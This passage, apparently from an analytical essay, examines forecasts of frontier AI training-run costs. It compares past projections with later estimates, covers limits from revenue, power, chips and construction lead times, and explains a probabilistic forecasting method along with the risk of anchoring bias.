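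Cottier lowered his forecast of growth in training costs partly because of company revenue. He had first combined the trend for all systems with the slower trend for the largest systems, which gave growth of 0.39 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, a run would cost $200 billion around 2035. He compared this with Alphabet's 2021 revenue of $257.6 billion. He thought it implausible that Alphabet would spend most of its revenue on one run at the time, but very plausible ten or more years later. He put the chance of such a run by 2035 above 10% but not above 50%, and concluded that growth had to be slower than 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Other forecasts of a slowdown also influenced him. He cut the rate by a quarter, to about 0.3, and then to 0.2 because he gave weight to Cotra's view.

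Later estimates are closer to Cottier's original growth rate than to the one he chose after considering the revenue ceiling, so that adjustment made his forecast less accurate for the early 2020s. Cottier and colleagues found growth of 0.38 orders of magnitude a year. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) gives a doubling time equivalent to 0.45. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told Meyer that costs were roughly tripling each year, which is equivalent to about 0.48.

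Cottier's forecast of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year may still prove right as a long-run average. It applies from 2025 until somebody trains a transformative model, and he expected growth to exceed 0.3 during some shorter stretches. The evidence since 2025 is thin. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg finds that the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026. That is about 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, slower than the earlier estimates but faster than Cottier's.

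If growth continues at 2.4 times a year from GPT-4.5's amortised cost of $200 million, a run will cost $233 billion in early 2033. The simple extrapolation's forecast therefore still looks accurate, but only because two errors offset each other. It put the largest run at $60 million at the start of 2025, less than a third of what GPT-4.5 cost, and it used a higher growth rate than later studies found. At Cottier's rate of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, costs starting from the same $200 million would reach $233 billion in 2040.

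Two other forecasts are still open:

- In 2024, Cottier and colleagues expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. Growth of 2.4 times a year from GPT-4.5 would take the amortised cost to $1 billion around the end of 2026, so this is on course.
- Epoch AI's projection of $140 billion by 2030, which Sevilla described to Meyer as a naive extrapolation, looks too high. To get there from GPT-4.5's amortised cost by the end of 2030, costs would have to triple every year. At 2.4 times a year, they would reach about $34 billion.

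### The CSET trendline and the runs of 2026

The CSET trendline implied that by June 2026 a single training run would cost more than US GDP. By Poleg's reading of the data, the most expensive run as of July 2026 had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Lohn and Musser were right to expect the trend to break well before June 2026.

Lohn and Musser were less accurate about when the trend broke. They wrote that the 3.4-month doubling time had continued largely uninterrupted until GPT-3, although by their own figures GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute the trendline projected. alexlyzhov had already dated the break to 2018. The trendline's projected cost of $450 million for the end of 2021 was also far too high. Cottier was 70% confident that the most expensive run of that year cost less than a tenth as much. GPT-4.5 came close to $450 million, on the same rental measure, about three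 years later than the trendline projected.

After the trend ended, training compute still grew four- or fivefold a year, a severe slowdown from tenfold but enough to produce large increases within a few years. Grok 4, in 2025, used about 1,700 times the compute of GPT-3, although Lohn and Musser had expected future progress to depend more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on scaling up.

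The test for 2026 is incomplete. Developers of the leading closed models rarely disclose what a run cost, and Epoch AI's cost estimates cover only some models, so the record that Poleg tracks could miss the year's most expensive run.

A training run can't cost more than the company's total spending on computing. Anthropic spent about $19 billion on computing for all purposes in the first nine months of 2026, based on Tom's Hardware's figure for the first half and Epoch AI's for the third quarter, so no run it paid for in that period can have cost $20 billion. OpenAI's commitment of about $50 billion for the year would be enough for a $20 billion run, but the run would take two fifths of that money, a far larger share than all its final runs took in 2024.

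Carey's ceiling is easier to exceed if it applies to the upfront cost. OpenAI's Abilene system has an estimated price above $20 billion, so a single run that used the whole system would exceed the ceiling on that measure. But Carey based his limit on yearly research budgets, and a company charges those budgets only for the computing it uses, so amortised cost is the fairer test.

### Power and chips

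Physical limits can stop a run from growing while the developer still has money to spend. Lohn and Musser noted in the CSET report that graphics chips were scarce, with excess demand pushing them to two or three times their retail price. They also noted that splitting a very large model across many processors created "traffic jams" in the flow of data.

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030 and concluded that electricity would probably run short first, followed by chips. To estimate how much power a run would need, it started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip needed 1.7 kilowatts, so the run needed 27 megawatts. A run on trend for 2030 would use 2×10²⁹ FLOP, 5,000 times as much compute as Llama. Power needs would grow more slowly, because chips would be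 four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic would double the work done per watt, and the run could last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

The supply side is less certain:

1. US data centres had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts in 2024. At 15% growth a year, they could have 90 gigawatts by 2030.
2. Uses other than AI would take about 60 gigawatts, leaving 30.
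3. The company with the largest share might have a third of that, and could devote 80% of its share to one run, which comes to about 8 gigawatts.

Epoch AI estimates a range of 2 to 45 gigawatts spread over many sites, given the uncertainty in these inputs. A single campus could probably have 1 to 5 gigawatts.

Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt of data centre costs $38 billion upfront, so these limits can be compared with revenue. A 5-gigawatt campus would cost $190 billion, well under half of Alphabet's yearly revenue of about $510 billion. Alphabet would run out of power at one site long before it had spent a year's revenue there. For OpenAI, revenue is the tighter limit, since a single gigawatt costs more than the $35 billion of revenue it expects for 2026. At 45 gigawatts, the cost would be $1.7 trillion, and revenue would be the tighter limit for Alphabet too.

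Epoch AI's central estimate is that factories could make enough chips by 2030 for a training run of about 9×10²⁹ FLOP, with a range of 1×10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰. Training data might run out sooner or much later, with estimates from 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² FLOP, a range too wide to help much with a forecast.

### Construction time and pauses

Bigger investments take longer to turn into working computers. Epoch AI estimates the lead time for each scale of investment, from the decision to invest until the computers are usable.

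| Main constraint | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

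Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. If the trend at the time had continued, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it to about 2035. Epoch AI also expects investors to wait to see what one cluster earns before paying for the next, and longer lead times extend that wait. There are exceptions to these lead times, such as the first phase of Colossus, which xAI built in 122 days.

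The predicted slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. The forecast assumed that OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2 times a year, but Epoch AI now estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing 3 times a year and Anthropic's 4 times. A company can also keep growing its largest run for another year or two by giving training a bigger share of its compute, even if lead times slow the growth of the total.

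Lead times have nevertheless limited what Anthropic can do with its money. Tom's Hardware reports that the company bought the capacity it was using in 2026 about 12 to 18 months in advance. Anthropic says customers have consistently wanted more than its computers could provide, and its large cash reserve did not end the shortage. The rest of the industry has the same problem. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a model in which the world's capacity to produce tokens grows three to four times a year, while demand appears to grow about tenfold. When customers would pay for every available chip, a developer that does a larger training run loses sales in addition to spending more money.

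Developers have avoided some of these limits by running the same chips for longer. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI.

A developer can also stop a run for safety reasons, and its revenue won't show when that will happen. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Delays this short hardly affect a forecast of training costs. If costs grow 2.4 times a year, a one-month delay makes the largest run at a given date about 7% cheaper, while a one-year pause would cut its cost by more than half.

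## How to forecast with an uncertain ceiling

Nobody knows exactly how much a company would put into one training run. A forecaster who thinks the limit could be anywhere from $20 billion to $500 billion can still work out when spending would reach it, as long as the answer is a range of dates with probabilities attached. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose a cost measure, and use it for both the run and the ceiling.
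2. Choose the payer, meaning the company or government that has to find the money.
3. Set a low, a middle and a high ceiling, and give each a weight.
4. Do the same for the yearly growth in cost.
5. Calculate a date for every pair of ceiling and growth rate, and add up the weights.
6. Change one input at a time to see which of them moves the date most.
7. Write down, in advance, which observations would change the weights.

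### A grid of nine dates

Suppose a company has $100 billion of yearly revenue and its largest run needs a cluster that costs $1 billion upfront. The low ceiling is $20 billion, which the company might spare from its own cash. The middle ceiling is $100 billion, a year's revenue. The high ceiling is $500 billion, most of which would have to come from investors and lenders.

The growth rates are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. The slowest is Ben Cottier's judgement of the long-run rate, the middle one is the measured growth of upfront costs, and the fastest is slightly more than a tripling every year. The time-to-ceiling formula gives the number of years until costs reach the ceiling for each pair of ceiling and growth rate.

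| Growth a year | $20 billion | $100 billion | $500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (1.6 times) | 6.5 | 10.0 | 13.5 |
| 0.4 (2.5 times) | 3.3 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 (3.2 times) | 2.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 |

The grid holds the ceilings fixed. If a ceiling rises with revenue, the forecaster must first subtract revenue growth from cost growth.

Suppose the forecaster gives the middle ceiling a weight of 50% and the other two 25% each, and does the same for growth. Each cell's weight is its ceiling weight multiplied by its growth weight, so the centre gets 25%, each corner 6.25%, and each of the other four cells 12.5%. Adding the weights in order of date gives a 31% chance that the cost reaches the ceiling within four years, 56% within five and 81% within seven. The median is 5.0 years, but the average is 6.0 because the two slowest cells have much later dates.

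The date when training costs reach the ceiling depends more on how fast costs grow than on how high the ceiling is. If the ceiling is $100 billion, going from the fastest growth to the slowest delays the date by six years. If costs grow by 0.4 orders of magnitude per year, going from the lowest ceiling to the highest delays it by only three and a half years, although the highest is 25 times the lowest. The ceilings would have to range from about $6 billion to $1.6 trillion to change the date by six years.

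The same is true of the weights. Moving 20 percentage points of weight from the $500 billion ceiling to the $20 billion one leaves the median at 5.0 years, while moving 20 points from the fastest growth rate to the slowest raises it to 6.5 years.

This result depends on the ranges. If a forecaster were sure that costs would grow by 0.4 a year, only the ceiling would still be uncertain.

### Why spending should slow before it reaches the ceiling

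Growth in training costs will probably slow before it reaches the ceiling. As a run takes up more of a company's money, more people have to approve it, lenders ask for higher interest, and the company has to give up more of its other plans. The grid leaves out this slowdown and assumes that costs grow at full speed until they hit the ceiling, then stop.

A soft cap makes growth fall as spending approaches the ceiling. One simple version multiplies the normal growth rate by the unspent share of the ceiling:

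growth at cost C = g × (1 − C / L)

Here L is the ceiling and g is the growth rate when costs are far below it. If g is 0.4 and the ceiling is $100 billion, the growth rate is 0.36 when a run costs $10 billion, 0.2 at $50 billion and 0.04 at $90 billion.

A more gradual version makes growth proportional to the number of orders of magnitude left before the ceiling. Growth then slows immediately and has halved by $10 billion, when one of the original two orders of magnitude remains. The table shows the cost of the largest run under each assumption, in billions of dollars.

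| Years from now | Hard cap | Slows near the ceiling | Slows from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 16 | 14 | 8 |
| 5 | 100 | 50 | 18 |
| 7 | 100 | 86 | 32 |
| 10 | 100 | 99 | 54 |

The forecasts use the same starting cost, growth rate and ceiling, but after five years the highest is more than five times the lowest. Under either soft cap, the cost never reaches the ceiling, so a forecaster has to forecast when it will reach some share of the ceiling. Under the soft cap that slows growth near the ceiling, the cost reaches half the ceiling at almost exactly the date when it would hit the hard cap. The nine dates in the grid therefore still hold if the forecaster reads them as the years when spending passes half the ceiling.

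Little evidence favors one curve over the other. Neither would have predicted the stall after 2018, which began when costs were less than a thousandth of Carey's limit.

A company's revenue is also a poor hard cap because the company can raise outside money and spend more than it earns in revenue. A 2025 forecast that assigned zero probability to costs above Anthropic's revenue that year would have ruled out a training run on all the TPU systems the company has since agreed to lease. The grid assigns a 25% weight to a ceiling of five times revenue. That weight is probably too high for a company as large as Alphabet but may be about right for a fast-growing developer.

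### Taking the lowest of several limits

Available money, willingness to pay, chips and electricity each limit how large a training run can grow. To find the ceiling, a forecaster converts every limit into dollars, using the same cost measure and date, and takes the lowest. If a company could raise $100 billion, expects a return that justifies $60 billion, and has a site with enough power for a $190 billion cluster, the ceiling is $60 billion.

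When the limits are uncertain, the forecaster should draw one possible value for each, keep the lowest as the ceiling, and repeat this many times. Taking the lowest of the median estimates instead gives a ceiling that is too high. For example, if three independent limits each have a 50% chance of being above $100 billion, the chance that all three are is only 12.5%.

The binding limit can also change over time. If the company's financial limit is $100 billion and grows 50% a year, while the power limit is $190 billion and grows 15% a year, money is the tighter limit for about two and a half years, and then power is.

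### Inputs that move together

Drawing each input independently is a mistake when the same events affect several of them. Strong sales of AI products raise a company's revenue, investors' willingness to fund it, and its reason to spend, and weak sales lower all three. In the example with three limits, the chance that all of them are above $100 billion is 12.5% if they are independent and 50% if they always move together.

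The grid has the same problem, since it gives slow growth with a $500 billion ceiling the same weight as fast growth with a $500 billion ceiling. A better method is to start from how well AI sells and choose the other inputs to match. These weights keep the totals for each ceiling and each growth rate the same as before but make matching pairs more likely:

| Growth a year | $20 billion | $100 billion | $500 billion |
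|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15% | 8% | 2% |
| 0.4 | 8% | 34% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 8% | 15% |

The forecast becomes more certain about the date:

| Chance of reaching the ceiling within | Independent inputs | Linked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6% | 2% |
| 4 years | 31% | 18% |
| 5 years | 56% | 52% |
| 7 years | 81% | 90% |
| 10 years | 94% | 98% |

The dates bunch together because a higher ceiling takes longer to reach but faster growth shortens the wait. If each ceiling always came with its matching growth rate, the wait could only be 5.0, 5.4 or 6.5 years.

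Linking the inputs, however, makes the spending forecast less certain. After five years at the fastest growth rate, a run would cost $316 billion if the ceiling allowed it. The chance of a run costing that much is 6% when the inputs are independent and 15% when they are linked. A forecaster estimating the compute of the largest run would therefore underestimate the chance of a very large one by drawing the inputs separately.

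### Cottier's intervals and adjustments

Cottier's 2023 forecast for Epoch AI put a $233 billion run in 2040, using the same formula as the grid with a single ceiling. He first tried to calculate a 90% interval for the date from a full probability distribution for growth, but the results were nonsensical, with some predictions of 100 years. This was probably because the formula divides by growth. From his starting cost of $380 million, a run takes 14 years to reach $233 billion at 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, 28 years at 0.1 and 140 years at 0.02. A few sampled growth rates close to zero can therefore distort the average. Forecasting the cost in a given year avoids this problem because it multiplies by growth instead of dividing by it.

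Cottier instead ran the model with the low and high ends of his growth range and took the extreme dates it gave. His latest date, 2062, is close to what the formula gives for the slowest growth, 0.1, combined with the lowest starting cost, $55 million. He thought there was about a 1-in-20 chance of a value that extreme in each case, so if the two were independent, both would occur in only about 1 in 400 cases. He acknowledged that his date intervals may be too wide, but he also held the ceiling fixed, which makes them too narrow. A ceiling five times higher would add three and a half years to his central date.

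His adjustments to the starting cost were careful. He listed the reasons his estimates might be too high and put a number on each:

- Large buyers get discounts, which lowers the average cost by 39%.
- Chips get cheaper after their release, which lowers it by another 25%.

Together these would cut the estimates to 46% of their original value. He then listed the reasons they might be too low:

- Some developers rent from cloud companies that charge a profit margin, which adds 40% on average.
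- Electricity adds 20%.
- Networking and other equipment adds 20%.

These would double the estimates, so the two sets of corrections nearly cancel, which surprised him. He doubled the result anyway because other people's estimates were much higher than his.

He itemised the starting cost but relied on intuition and Cotra's forecast for growth, and his adjustment to growth mattered far more. Doubling the starting cost brings the date forward by a year and a half at his final growth rate, whereas cutting growth from 0.39 to 0.2 delays it by almost seven years.

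Cottier also took the ceiling of 1% of GDP from Cotra, so their forecasts are not independent. Averaging them would count part of her reasoning twice.

### Epoch AI's three investment scenarios

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts how many notable AI models developers will train with more than a given amount of compute. One input is the upfront hardware cost of the largest run, which starts at about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025 and follows one of three scenarios. The growth rates in the table are averages from then to the beginning of 2030.

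| Scenario | Cluster by 2030 | Average growth a year | After 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 0.20 | Flat |
| Median | $200 billion | 0.36 | 20% a year |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 0.50 | 30% a year |

In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints, and companies finish the clusters they are already building but don't build much larger ones. In the median scenario, revenue grows fast enough to support the existing trend until limits on power and chip production slow it. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy and bring in trillions of dollars within a decade, and developers avoid the usual construction delays.

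The growth rates are close to the three in the grid, and each is paired with a matching level of spending. Each scenario therefore accounts for correlation between the inputs by describing a consistent future, whereas Cottier's method treats them separately. The median and aggressive scenarios also include a soft cap, with investment growing much more slowly after 2030.

Epoch AI describes the median scenario, which rises from $3 billion to $200 billion in five years, as a continuation of the historical trend of roughly tripling each year. But tripling each year would reach about $730 billion, and reaching $200 billion takes growth of only 2.3 times a year.

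Part of the difference comes from a check on electricity. The median and aggressive scenarios originally had clusters of about $300 billion and $2 trillion. Epoch AI added up the chips that all the projected models would need, since total training compute in the median scenario is about five times that of the largest run. The chips would have used an implausible amount of power, so Epoch AI cut the clusters to $200 billion and $1 trillion. This is a rough way of taking the lowest of several limits.

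Even after the cut, training in the aggressive scenario needs about 700 gigawatts in 2030. That is as much as the highest forecast of demand for all AI uses in a report from RAND, a research organisation. The median scenario needs 50 gigawatts, about half of what Epoch AI expected all the world's AI data centres to have by then.

The scenarios have no probabilities. The model's 80% intervals cover uncertainty about hardware, the length of runs and the spread of compute among models, but not about which scenario will happen. Thirteen staff members also forecast investment in 2028, and the chosen paths roughly match their average. This is a useful check on the authors' judgement, but colleagues who work from the same data are likely to make the same mistakes.

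Epoch AI tested the forecasting model by changing one input at a time. Investment affected the results less than the total number of AI models or the spread of compute among them, even though the largest investment assumed for 2030 was 33 times the smallest. This is because the test counted models above 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold that the largest runs will far exceed by 2030. Investment would matter much more in a forecast of the largest run, so that forecast needs its own sensitivity test.

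A forecaster who wants probabilities could give each scenario a weight and revise the weights as evidence arrives. The conservative scenario already deserves less weight than it did in 2025, because a run that used all of OpenAI's Abilene system would nearly reach that scenario's level for 2030.

### The pull of the first number

Every step of the procedure requires someone to choose numbers, and people who start from a number tend to stay too close to it. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) called this anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. In one of their experiments, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 for those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 for those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not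 reduce the effect.

In another experiment, closer to forecasting growth, students had five seconds to estimate the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 8. The median answer was 512 when the numbers were shown in ascending order and 2,250 when they were shown in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had time for only a few multiplications, and both groups then adjusted upwards by far too little. A forecaster who looks at two or three years of growth and guesses the rest could easily make the same error.

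Later research supports the basic finding. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues asked 36 groups of participants four anchoring questions from a 1995 study. They covered the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born each day in the United States. All four questions produced a clear effect in every group, and the effects were larger than in the original study, although the two designs differed. The replication did not use the wheel.

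*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 measured effects, found a large average effect even after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The effect was weaker or absent when people saw a number without comparing it with anything. Forecasters who use revenue as a ceiling do compare it with the cost of a run, so they are in the situation where anchoring is strong. Intelligence may not protect them much. *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect* (Teovanović, 2019) found that susceptibility had little to do with intelligence, reflectiveness or personality in the sample as a whole.

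Unlike a number on a wheel, revenue carries real information about what a company can pay, but a forecaster may adjust it too little. Alphabet's revenue is about $510 billion a year. By the rough calculation given earlier, $33 billion to $83 billion of its spending would go to training, research and internal use at Google DeepMind. If final runts took 10% to 23% of that, as at the developers with published estimates, they would cost $3 billion to $19 billion in total. A forecaster who started from $510 billion and cut it by nine tenths might consider that a drastic adjustment, but the result, $51 billion, would still be more than twice the top of that range.

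### Ways to reduce anchoring

The best way to handle an uncertain ceiling is to make a second forecast from a different starting point, preferably with someone who has not seen the first. For the largest run, the natural starting point other than revenue is the cost of recent runs. Extending the trend from GPT-4.5 gives about $1 billion by the end of 2026, below the $3 billion to $19 billion estimated from Alphabet's accounts. One reason for the gap is that the higher figure covers all of a company's final runs in a year. The forecaster should look for other reasons before averaging the two.

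The second starting point should share as few inputs as possible with the first. Tversky and Kahneman note that people grow more confident when several pieces of evidence agree, even though overlapping evidence agrees more often and makes predictions less accurate. The two estimates here are not fully independent, because the lower share for final runs depends partly on the estimated cost of GPT-4.5.

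Anchoring also makes ranges too narrow, since people tend to start from their best guess and don't move far enough from it. In most of the studies Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, the true value fell outside people's 98% ranges about 30% of the time. Setting the low and high ceilings before the middle one may help, because there is then no best guess to anchor on.

The wording of a question also affects the forecast. In one experiment with 24 quantities, such as the distance by air from New Delhi to Peking, people named values that they thought the truth had a 10% chance of lying beyond, but it lay beyond them 24% of the time. A second group saw those values and put the chance at 34% on average, when the actual rate was 26%. A forecaster could therefore ask both what cost has a 10% chance of being exceeded and how likely a run is to cost more than $100 billion. If the answers conflict, the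 truth probably lies between them.

Wider uncertainty makes both early and late dates more likely. Suppose the forecaster moves 10 percentage points of probability from the middle ceiling to each of the other two, and does the same for growth. If the ceiling and growth are independent, the chance of reaching the ceiling within three years rises from 6% to 12%, and the chance that it takes ten years or more rises from 19% to 23%.

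When a forecast combines several limits, it is safer to calculate the chance that at least one will stop a run than to guess it, because people underestimate how often at least one of many unlikely things will happen. If seven possible obstacles each have a 10% chance of stopping a run, and they are independent, the chance that at least one of them stops it is 52%.

### Observations that should move the estimate

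The forecaster should decide which evidence would matter before seeing it, since it is easy to explain away an inconvenient result afterwards. The most useful observations each bear on a particular input:

| Observation | Input | How to revise it |
|---|---|---|
| A company's filings show that training takes a larger share of revenue | Ceiling | Raise it |
| Lenders finance clusters without a guarantee, at little extra interest | Ceiling | Raise it |
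| A developer misses its fundraising target or accepts a lower valuation | Ceiling | Lower it |
| A larger run brings in little more revenue than a smaller one | Ceiling and growth | Lower both |
| Companies cancel or delay orders for computers | Growth over the next year or two | Lower it |
| Permits, satellite images or suppliers' accounts reveal a much larger cluster | Growth | Raise it |
| A government takes over the largest project | Payer | Start again with a new ceiling |

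Financing terms can change before revenue does. Anthropic's TPU deal included loans with and without a guarantee, at different interest rates. A smaller gap between those rates in later deals would suggest that lenders had become more confident in AI developers' ability to pay. If lenders stopped offering such loans, a ceiling above revenue would become much less likely.

Some observations let the forecaster calculate new weights for the growth rates. Suppose that two years after the forecast, the largest cluster used for a run costs about $3 billion. The forecast for that date was $2.5 billion, $6.3 billion or $10 billion, depending on the growth rate. Cost estimates are uncertain, so the result doesn't rule out any of the three rates. The forecaster might judge it four times as likely under the slowest rate, and twice as likely under the middle rate, as under the fastest. The weights of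 25%, 50% and 25% then become 44%, 44% and 11%. If the forecaster starts again from $3 billion with these weights and the original weights for the ceilings, the median date moves from 5.0 to about 6.1 years after the first forecast.

An announcement that a company's run rate has doubled calls for a smaller revision. At the middle growth rate, doubling the ceiling adds only nine months before the cost reaches it, and the forecaster may have already expected the sales behind the announcement. If the company also orders larger clusters because of those sales, the cost should grow faster and could reach the new ceiling sooner than it would have reached the old one.
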